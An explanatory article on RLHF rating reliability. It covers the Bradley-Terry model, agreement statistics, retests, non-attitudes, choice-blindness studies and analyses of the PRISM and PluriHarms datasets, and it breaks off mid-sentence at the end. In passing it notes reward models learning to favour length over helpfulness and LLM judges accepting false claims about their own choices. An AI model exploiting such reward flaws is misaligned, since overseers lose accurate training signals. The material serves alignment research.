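# Which value judgements ordinary raters can make reliably without specialist training

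## How human ratings train AI systems and what makes a judgement reliable

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It learns to do this from a vast collection of human writing, which includes insults, bad advice and prejudice. Developers therefore train the model further on people's judgements of which of its answers are better. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a sample of outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the sort they favoured.

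Many of these ratings are value judgements, which are claims that something is good or bad, right or wrong, or better or worse. A rater may have to decide whether a reply is harmful, unfair to someone, or kind enough to a person in distress. Developers rely heavily on ordinary raters, who have no professional training in the matter they judge. Many are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. For some work, developers use experts such as physicians or lawyers. It matters which judgements ordinary raters can make well, because a model trained on their ratings learns their mistakes as well as their good sense.

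### From a click to a trained model

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their mother developed an infection after an operation and that the hospital took two days to find it, then asks whether the surgeon was negligent. The model produces two answers. Answer A is that the surgeon was clearly negligent and the family should complain. Answer B is that infections can follow an operation even when everyone does their job properly, with a list of what the family would need to find out. A rater reads both answers alongside the developer's instructions and chooses the one that seems better.

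*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. Raters first rank outputs on some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters have judged the same output, the developer combines their judgements, for example by majority. The developer then uses the results to build a reward model, a second model that scores any answer by predicting how people would rate it. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. The reward model scores the answers written during this last step, so no rater needs to read them. The click about the surgeon can therefore affect replies to questions about dentists, builders or teachers that no rater has read.

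Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model ranks the responses, sometimes by applying principles the developer has written. Coyne notes that this costs much less than paying people and that early studies found it worked about as well. Someone still has to choose the principles and decide whether the ranking model applies them sensibly.

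### The Bradley-Terry formula

A click shows which answer won and gives no hint of the margin. To get from clicks to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden quality score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

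where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A wins 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the winner, so in the 73% case it is about 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B.

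Only the gap between a reward model's scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. This is a problem for judgements of harm, because a rater who finds both answers harmful but has to pick one leaves the same record as a rater who finds both acceptable.

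The formula also assumes a good deal about raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions:

- preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
- a single score captures everything that matters about an answer;
- the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores;
- choices are independent of one another, and it makes no difference who is rating.

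Real raters are often inconsistent, and their preferences can be circular. A rater might prefer A to B because it is kinder, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is more accurate. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of methods for training AI on human preferences, attributes this to different qualities mattering most in different comparisons.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, showed that the formula fits exactly when each answer can be given a positive number such that, for every pair in the data, the odds of A beating B equal A's number divided by B's. So if A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A must beat C by four to one. When the data don't fit, training still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues proved that it finds the closest pattern the formula allows, giving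 more weight to pairs that appear more often. If each answer in the circle above beats the next by two to one and all pairs are equally common, the closest fit gives all three answers the same score. The reward model then predicts indifference in every pair, although the raters had a clear favourite in each.

Disagreement between people disappears in a similar way. If 73 raters out of 100 choose answer A, the score gap is about 1, whether all 100 were unsure and leaned towards A or 73 were certain of A and 27 equally certain of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the different types of rater behind such a result, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. The formula's defenders do not claim that human values really are single numbers. It is still useful for summarising choices, but the summary can be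 no better than the choices themselves.

### The facts inside a value judgement

A rater mostly needs facts to answer the question about the surgeon, even though it looks like a request for a moral verdict. The rater has to know whether there were signs of infection on the first day, whether earlier treatment would have changed the outcome, what legally counts as negligence, and what a competent surgeon would have done in the same position (the standard of care). The rater can address the part that is plainly about values, such as how much risk a surgeon may fairly leave a patient to bear, only after settling these questions.

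In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that values are tied to so many facts that model developers cannot cleanly separate the two. Their example is medical malpractice, where a correct answer may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Even a simple rule that mentions gender needs a system that can recognise gender, and they cite a test in which commercial classifiers had error rates of 1% on white men and up to 34% on black women. A good rule would produce unfair results if it relied on those classifiers.

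The mixture of factual and value judgements matters when choosing who should rate answers. A rater can have sensible views about what surgeons owe their patients and still pick the worse answer because he wrongly believes that infections only happen when someone has been careless. Giving him the medical facts might fix that. Two other raters might agree on every fact in the case but disagree about how much risk is tolerable, and more medical information won't resolve that. Preference data doesn't distinguish the first rater's mistake from the other two raters' disagreement.

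### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a judgement stays the same when someone repeats it, rewords the question or puts it to another rater. Validity is how far it measures what the developer wants it to measure. A judgement can be very reliable and not valid at all. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may prefer a longer answer because it seems more helpful, or reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong. If every rater favours longer answers, their ratings will agree with one another and stay the same a week later, but they will measure length rather than helpfulness.

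Checks on the reward model may not catch this. In one standard test, developers hold back some comparisons during training, then count how often the model predicts which answer the raters preferred. A reward model that has learnt to score long answers higher will do well on this test if those raters prefer long answers.

Adding raters helps when their mistakes are random and independent, because these tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct mistakes that raters share. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is mostly about shared mistakes, and lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback signals measure. They point to decades of psychology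 research on how people compare options, which shows that an irrelevant third option can shift the choice between two others and that an arbitrary starting number can pull an estimate towards it. They complain that researchers have rarely applied this work to ratings of open-ended text.

### Three standards for a value judgement

A rating can only be called valid against some standard it should match. A value judgement has at least three possible standards.

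One standard for judging a rater's answer is her own considered view, meaning what she would say with more time, more facts and fewer biases. Irving and Askell imagine the extreme case of a person who has all the knowledge in the world, can think for as long as she likes, and has had her biases pointed out to her. Philosophers call the view she would then reach reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell admit that real people don't have a perfectly rational self beneath their errors, and that it is unclear whether long reflection would bring each person to one definite answer. A more practical test is to give the rater the relevant facts and some time, and see whether she changes her mind.

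Another possible standard for a correct rating is the view of the people affected, or of the public. Irving and Askell's example is a trust game, in which an investor hands money to a second player, the trustee, who decides how much to give back. The right amount to return may be at least half in one community and something else in another. They suggest that an experimenter could find out by asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return. Asking how much most trustees *do* return would not answer the question. By this standard, a spread of answers may accurately reflect the community's views rather than mistakes by the raters. Coyne argues that statistics of agreement between raters are therefore inappropriate here. He also describes a stronger version, in which a representative group of raters has the authority to decide how the system should behave, like a small legislature.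 Their ratings are then decisions rather than estimates, so a better-informed opinion cannot prove them wrong.

The remaining candidate is an independent standard, one that does not depend on what the rater or the public thinks. Expert judgement usually stands in for it. UK AISI's agenda relies on such a standard by assuming that outputs have a true quality which someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it at once. This assumption is reasonable for computer code, which works or doesn't. It is harder to defend when the question is whether a joke is cruel, and philosophers dispute whether anyone is an expert on moral questions. Professionals are also not always the best judges by such a standard. Coyne draws on the idea that often only people in a situation can foresee how a decision will harm them, which is a reason to recruit a wide range of raters even when the aim is to establish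 the facts about harm.

The same rating can meet one of these standards and fail another. A rater might pick answer A, which blames the surgeon, and still prefer it after an hour of thought, and most former patients might choose it too. If a panel of surgeons and lawyers then reads the records and finds that the surgeon did everything a competent colleague would have done, the rating matches the rater's considered view and the view of the people affected, but it is wrong by the independent standard. In another case, a rater who believes, after long reflection, that children must look after their parents at home may mark down a reply that advises a daughter to move her father into a care home. Most of the public may find the advice decent, and there may be no expert finding to settle the disagreement.

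Developers have often judged raters by a different standard, the developers' own opinions. OpenAI said openly in 2022 that it was aligning InstructGPT to its researchers' preferences, and Coyne reports that agreement with them below 75% counted against an applicant for the rating work. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. A rater who matches the developer's answers has shown that he understands what the developer wants, but not necessarily that he has tracked the public's view or the truth about harm. Coyne thinks that pipelines often muddle these aims. A company that wants to learn community standards defeats its own purpose if it removes every rater who disagrees with its staff. Coyne also complains that OpenAI asked its raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear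 whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. He suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters so often disagree.

### What people know about their own values

Sophie Bridgers and her co-authors, who argue for combining human and AI judgement, say that humans are accurate about human values by definition, but not always in practice. Something is a human value only if people actually hold it, so if no human would endorse an AI system's action, even when judging under the best conditions, the action is not in line with human values. Under ordinary conditions, though, people can misjudge their own values and what those values imply for a particular decision, because of time pressure, gaps in expertise, poor incentives or the form of the question. That is a reason to test raters' judgements even when the aim is to capture human values. Bridgers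 has since conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word, and puts it more plainly: humans are the source of information about human values, even if it is hard to get the information out of them.

A critic replied that a sufficiently capable AI system could predict what a committee of humans would say about a proposal, which would make the committee unnecessary. Bridgers answered that somebody would still have to check the predictions, and that this takes some kind of human input. Her answer seems right, but the definitional claim is only about values. It gives no authority to raters' beliefs about infections or the law, or to any single rater's beliefs about what other people value.

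*AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: people's judgement is biased and shifts with context; they hold different values and dispute them; they have limited attention and can review only a limited number of outputs; they have a limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise; and they cannot verify work beyond their expertise. The paper argues that people's judgements enter at every stage of training and oversight, and that researchers have neglected the psychology of those judgements.

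All five can arise in the question about the surgeon. A rater may favour answer A because it sounds confident. Two raters may weigh a patient's safety against fairness to the doctor differently without either being mistaken. Someone on the fortieth comparison of the afternoon may only skim answer B. Every rater has to work out what would have happened if the hospital had found the infection a day earlier, which is hard even with the records. A rater without medical training cannot check whether such infections can follow good care, as answer B claims.

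## Testing whether raters hold the judgement they report

A rater who picks answer A in the surgeon case may have a firm opinion. He may also have formed one while reading, and might have formed the opposite one if answer B had come first. Or he may have had no opinion and clicked because the page required an answer. The developer receives the same click in all three cases, so to tell them apart, researchers compare his answer with other people's or ask him again under slightly different conditions.

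### Agreement between raters

The cheapest test needs only two people who have rated the same items. Simply counting how often they agree can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each read the same 100 answers, each calls 90 of them harmless, and they agree on 90. Their ratings must then look like this:

| | Rater 2: harmless | Rater 2: harmful |
|---|---|---|
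| Rater 1: harmless | 85 | 5 |
| Rater 1: harmful | 5 | 5 |

Two people who labelled at random, but kept to nine "harmless" labels in every ten, would both say "harmless" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). They would agree on 82% of answers without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

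A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here 0.44 is a fairer description than 90% because, as the table shows, at least one rater called 15 of the answers harmful, and the raters agreed on only 5 of those. If each rater had called half the answers harmful and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

Kappa is undefined when all raters give the same answer to every item, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This happened in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI systems use what they remember about a person, when annotators gave the same answer in all 400 judgements about whether a person's preference still held. When they judged whether the preference applied to the situation, both answers were common, and they agreed 99.25% of the time, with a kappa of 0.985. *PairPref* points out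 that agreement on the most common answer doesn't establish agreement on the exceptions, which in safety work are often the harmful answers that the developer most wants to find.

Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement corrected for chance, and it works with any number of raters, even if some skipped items. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two AI responses were. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning.

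Low agreement between raters has at least two possible explanations. The raters may have been guessing, or they may have had steady views that differed. Agreement statistics can't distinguish between the two, and they can't detect a mistake that all the raters share.

Tests of whether individual raters hold a judgement also measure something different from the stability of the combined label. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion-labelled texts in 28 languages, checks the combined label by randomly splitting each text's ratings into two halves and counting how often both halves produce the same result, which they did more than 60% of the time. Adding raters tends to raise this figure without making any two people agree more. If 70% of people would call a joke cruel, two raters chosen at random will agree about it only 58% of the time, but a majority of 101 raters will almost always call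 it cruel. A developer who checks only the majority label could miss the 30% who disagree.

### The same item again

To find out whether a rater's answer is stable, the developer has to ask her again. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes this as the standard check on an individual rater, but a costly one, and warns that repeats can cause new problems because people get careless or relax their standards when tired. If the repeat comes too soon, the rater may also simply remember her first answer.

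*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies survey research to RLHF. It recommends repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and preferably repeating them in another session. The researchers calculate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 job.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Ten people compared pairs of AI answers, chose the one they would rather receive from each pair, and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Where the first preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29 cases (59%), too few cases to distinguish that rate from chance. The rate for the other 46 was about 74%. One might expect people to be consistent in these judgements,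 since they were judging what they themselves would like.

The researchers responded by testing their models only on comparisons where raters had a strong preference. A developer who records only which option raters chose, and not how strongly they preferred it, can't do that, so the least stable choices count as much as the others.

Experts' judgements can also change over time. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels for its causal role. Months later the reader divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The two sets of labels followed much the same sequence, offset by one step, so the reader was probably not guessing. One reader and three myths are thin evidence, and the labels were not value judgements. But a rater judging harm might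 similarly notice a sentence blaming a surgeon every time, yet call it harmful in March and merely blunt in June.

Retesting can underrate a rater who had a good reason to change her mind. It also doesn't reveal settled mistakes, because a rater who wrongly believes that every infection means negligence will give the same answer both times.

### The same item in other words

Another test is to reword the question without changing its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues give "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a fair pair. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are not a fair pair, because the second adds a requirement. If a rater's ratings differ a lot between fair versions, she is probably reacting to the wording. Psychologists have found, for example, that people choose differently when told about a 90% survival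 rate than a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

The developer can give each version to a different group of raters, which takes little effort and shows whether the wording changes the average rating. To find out which individuals it affects, the developer has to give both versions to the same people, some days apart. Either way, somebody has to decide that the two versions mean the same thing. A rater who scores them differently may have noticed a real difference that the researcher missed.

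### The same pair in reverse order

Raters usually see two answers side by side, and some will favour an answer because of its position. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recalls a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they explained their choices by citing differences that didn't exist.

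Many developers randomise which answer appears on which side. This stops position from favouring one answer across the whole dataset, but a choice that depended on position still provides no information about the answers. To detect such choices, developers have to show the same rater the pair again with the sides swapped.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* combined this with a retest, showing raters some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Every repeat was within one point of the original rating. Two random scores on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time, but raters who were guessing would be unlikely to manage it on every repeat. Together with the low alpha for meaning, this suggests that the raters held fairly steady views but disagreed with one another. Combining the two tests saves money, but when a rater fails, the developer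 can't tell whether the delay or the order was responsible.

### Related items compared

A rater's answers to different questions about the same value should be consistent. For example, a rater who marks down a reply for telling an employer about a man's illness should normally also mark down one that tells his landlord.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* proposes a stricter check for paired comparisons, which measures a rater's consistency by how often her choices are transitive, meaning that she picks A over C whenever she picks A over B and B over C. The check doesn't need to repeat any comparison. It doesn't work for scores on a scale, because any set of scores already puts the answers in order. A careful rater can also fail it if she judges different comparisons by different qualities.

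People's choices may also not match the values they report. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people how important various qualities were in an AI system, such as being factual or reflecting their values. The participants then talked to several systems and rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing a favourite. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, models or task design may have been responsible, so the weak correlation is not clear evidence that the participants were confused about their values.

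### Consistent raters who read the question differently

None of the repeat tests can detect whether raters interpret the same word differently. Suppose one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. If each rater keeps to her own meaning, she will give the same ratings next month and in either order, and her answers to related questions will be consistent. The raters will still disagree with one another, and the developer may mistake their different interpretations of "helpful" for different values.

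Psychologists say a question has measurement invariance if it works the same way for everyone who answers it. To test for this, researchers can interview raters about how they understood its wording. They can also look for differential item functioning, by finding people from different groups who answer most questions alike and checking whether they answer a particular one differently. If the raters really have different values, the system may need to allow for that, but if they understood a word differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

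### Answers from people with no opinion

The idea that people answer questions they have no opinion on comes from political surveys. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when researchers asked the same people the same political questions at different times, the answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no stable attitude to report. Survey researchers call an answer with no real opinion behind it a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and well-informed people also give them on questions they haven't thought about before. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the pattern of answers.

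A constructed preference is an opinion that someone puts together while answering. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971 that people may choose A over B but then give B the higher number when asked to score them. The political scientist John Zaller argued that people have many considerations about a subject and answer from whichever come to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues use this work to divide ratings into four types, each needing a different response:

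- With a non-attitude, the rater has no view, so the developer should exclude the rating or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference carries some information, but it depends on the wording and context. The developer should improve the question and read the answer with caution.
- A measurement artefact comes from the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale. The developer should fix the task or screen the raters.
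- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if she hasn't fully settled on it, and is fit for training.

The boundaries between the types are not sharp. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. Whether it is depends on why she picks B in the other 25%. The variation reflects something she cares about if she picks B when its kindness strikes her more, but not if she picks B whenever it is on the right.

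Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four types are needed even though statisticians already have models with separate noise levels for each rater and each item. Their reason is that such a model puts every rating on one scale of noisiness, whereas a constructed preference may be informative once the wording is fixed and a non-attitude never is. This is a good reason to keep the types apart in principle, but it is harder to establish whether anyone can sort real ratings into them.

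### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for evidence in two public datasets, chosen because the same person had sometimes rated very similar items. Most preference datasets don't allow this check.

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' PRISM study held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. Nobody told them what a good reply was. Kirk and colleagues accepted that the slider would add some noise to each person's ratings, because using it takes more thought than picking the best reply.

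The other dataset is about harm. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person scored the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100, on a scale that ran from a harmless question about the weather in Seattle to a harmful one about trafficking children. A language model had written versions of each request ranging from benign to plainly harmful, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones. People disagreed more about requests in the middle and upper part of the range.

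Ghafouri and colleagues counted a conflict whenever someone's scores for two similar items differed by 15 points or more. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often raters contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 conflicting PRISM pairs had identical replies, so in the others the rater may have been right to give different scores. The 673 PluriHarms pairs came from 100 people rating seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought that four of the seven deserved different scores. In one of those pairs, both requests asked how to win children's trust online, but one was about under-12s and the other about 14- to 16-year-olds. In a robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the rate of conflict was 54.9%, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain why this is so much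 higher than 19.9%.

The stricter analysis of PRISM used only cases where the prompt, reply and model were all the same. This left 44 conflicts, with an average gap of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these conflicts by hand.

| Type | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
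| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

The greeting is the most striking case. Its scores are hard to reconcile with a stable opinion, but they may have more ordinary causes. In PRISM's opening turn, participants saw replies from up to four models at once, so someone might score a plain greeting lower beside a warmer one. In later turns they saw two replies from the same model. Some of the repeated replies may therefore have appeared on the same screen, and a difference between their scores would reflect a slip with the slider more than a change over time.

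Ghafouri and colleagues chose these 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the percentages show how common non-attitudes are among these conflicts, not among ratings in general. They also judged each case partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. Their finding that every conflict over a greeting or similar small talk was a non-attitude is therefore close to an assumption of their method.

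For value judgements, the breakdown by subject is more useful than the totals. All 25 non-attitudes were about small talk or factual questions. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved plainly ethical or political content, and the researchers attributed 3 of those to constructed preferences and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. The PRISM analysis therefore gives almost no evidence that people lack opinions about values, and a little evidence that their opinions shift.

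### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The evidence on wording is better, though it rests on only three pairs of requests. The requests in each pair were worded differently, but Ghafouri and colleagues judged them equally harmful. The two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of 281 comparisons, but by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

In the most extreme case, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests about making a nuclear reactor run dangerously fast. The first asked for steps to override the boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and the second asked for a plan to maximise power by changing boron levels while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

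The results for the three pairs were quite different:

- For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 5.0% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart.
- For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22.2% did, but the two averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3).
- For the reactor requests, 24.2% did, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7.

Adding raters would help with the app questions, because individuals' answers moved in both directions and the differences cancelled out. For the reactor requests, more raters would only give a more precise measure of the shift caused by the wording, which moved the whole group's answers by about 15 points.

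One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the reactor pair is debatable. "Maximise power output" could sound like an engineer's ordinary aim to someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor. In that case the raters lacked a fact, and their views about danger may have been stable. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own small survey, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave equivalent wordings scores at least 15 points apart.

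### Dropping the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict. For each PluriHarms rater, they measured how widely her scores varied within each theme, such as privacy or harm to children. They divided this by the variation expected from a random selection of her own scores. A ratio near 1 means that her scores varied as much within a theme as they did overall. Most raters averaged below 1.

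The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. In their appendix, they describe repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority, with 50 as the dividing line, and report 17 flipped requests using only the more consistent half and 11 using only the less consistent half. If these are out of all 150 requests, they come to 11% and 7%, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain why these figures differ from 18.6%.

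The link between consistency and severity may come partly from the scale. A rater who scores most things near 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by her own usual variation probably corrects for only part of this. If her scores are near the top in most themes, they will hardly vary there, while a few low scores in other themes keep her usual variation high.

A more basic problem with the ratio is that the requests within a theme were not equally harmful, so a careful rater should give them different scores. A rater who gives 95 to everything that mentions children will look more consistent than one who separates an innocent question from a sinister one. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been paying closer attention to the differences.

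Flips may be less common in ordinary data, because PluriHarms contains so many borderline requests that a small shift in a rating can take it past 50. A stricter verdict also isn't necessarily a better one. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering this way improves the reward model.

In their analysis, age, education, politics and other traits predicted hardly any of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by recruiting different people. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation in the ratio, and differences between raters for about 11%. Some themes contain a wider range of requests than others, so the difference between themes needs checking with true repeats. If it holds, developers would do better to test each kind of judgement than to look for inconsistent raters.

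PluriHarms also contains evidence that people's ratings reflect something lasting. Li and colleagues showed the language model GPT-4.1 100 of a person's ratings and asked it to predict the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it saw everyone's average ratings instead, and about 39 for random guesses. Some of the improvement may come from learning that a person tends to give high ratings, but if raters had been purely guessing, seeing a person's own ratings would not have helped the model predict the rest.

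### Raters who do not notice a switched answer

Wu tested raters by showing them the answer they had rejected and telling them they had chosen it. The method comes from experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. In a later experiment on moral attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

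Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific. Each saw 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset and chose the better response in each pair. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of those ten, the page showed the response the participant had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91% went unnoticed (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps.

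One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then displayed the rival response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

This was not typical. Wu used language models, with some manual checking, to work out which response each explanation matched. In 21% of swaps it was the switched response, as here. In 34.5% it was the response the person had really chosen, and in 35.5% the explanation was too vague to match either. So in about a third of cases people seem to have remembered something of their real reasons but failed to notice, or to mention, that the text in front of them was different. Some awareness of the swaps was shown by 40% of participants, including nine who objected to none at the time but described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

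The 91% doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices were arbitrary, since participants made each choice with both responses in view, before the swap. Wu didn't ask them to choose again, and lists that as future work. The page with the swap showed only one response, whereas many rating platforms keep both on screen. Some pairs may also have been hard to tell apart, because the selection rule allowed responses that differed in little more than a tenth of their characters.

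The experiment does undermine the practice of asking raters to explain their choices as proof that they meant them. When raters missed a swap, their explanations were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write. A developer reading them would have had no reason to doubt them.

Replacing the raters with language models didn't solve the problem. Wu put similar false claims to 15 models from 2024 and 2025 that had each chosen a response and explained why. Nine of them almost always corrected the claim because they could still read their own explanation. Without that explanation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. When Wu told the models that the other response was much better, the typical model agreed about 91% of the time.

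Wu also trained reward models on data after deliberately reversing a share of the choices. Reversing 10% lowered the models' accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer would probably overlook. Reversing 30% did far more damage when the reversals were in close comparisons rather than easy ones. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also changed their minds most often on close comparisons.

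### Whether inattention explains the results

The raters may not have been concentrating. Prolific participants have an incentive to finish quickly, and someone on the hundredth item of a session could easily drag a slider to the wrong place. If inattention were the whole explanation, developers could exclude careless raters and keep the questions unchanged.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently. They add that the inconsistencies depend on the wording and the type of content, which random lapses wouldn't explain.

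The reply is only partly convincing. An attention check catches raters who ignore the task altogether, but people who pass one can still lose focus ten minutes later. Small talk is also where a bored rater would stop reading, so inattention explains the greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 at least as well as a non-attitude does. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that inattention probably explains why some people gave middling or high scores to a response that only repeated the question. The low rate of conflict on the Goldman Sachs questions is weak evidence against inattention, because even a distracted person can see that both are harmless.

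The difference between the reactor requests is harder to attribute to carelessness. Random lapses should affect both wordings about equally, yet the group's average was 15 points higher for one than for the other. The raters must have read closely enough for the wording to affect their ratings. Removing careless raters would not correct that shift and might make it clearer.

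## Moral judgements on which ordinary people agree and stay consistent

PRISM and PluriHarms were not designed to retest people, so they offer only patchy evidence about which moral opinions are stable. A few researchers have deliberately asked the same people the same moral questions several times. Their results, together with studies of agreement between people, suggest that ordinary raters are extremely reliable on some moral judgements and only moderately reliable on others.

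### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people on Prolific to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Each participant judged 60 pairs per session and could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the first study, the patients differed in decades of life gained, number of dependent children, past alcohol consumption and number of serious crimes committed. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, number of elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, hours they could work after the transplant and weight.

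Six of the pairs appeared in every session. In the second study they appeared twice per session, so anyone who finished the study judged each of these pairs 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients' sides and shuffled the order of the features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

Three of the six pairs in the second study were meant to be easy. In one, patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B would gain 10. Patient A also had someone to look after, was less overweight, and could work afterwards, which patient B could not. Both had waited equally long. The other three pairs involved real trade-offs. In the most divisive, patient B would gain 20 years to patient A's 10 and could work twice as many hours, but patient A had an elderly dependant and had waited two years longer.

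Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for their first study and 82 for their second, but based their results on the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. For each pair of patients, they measured stability as the share of a person's answers that favored the patient that person chose more often. In the second study, average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% for the easy pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% for the hard ones.

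This scale starts at 50%, and even someone who tossed a coin would usually score more than that, because 20 tosses rarely produce exactly ten heads. The more common side comes up 11.8 times on average, so the expected score is

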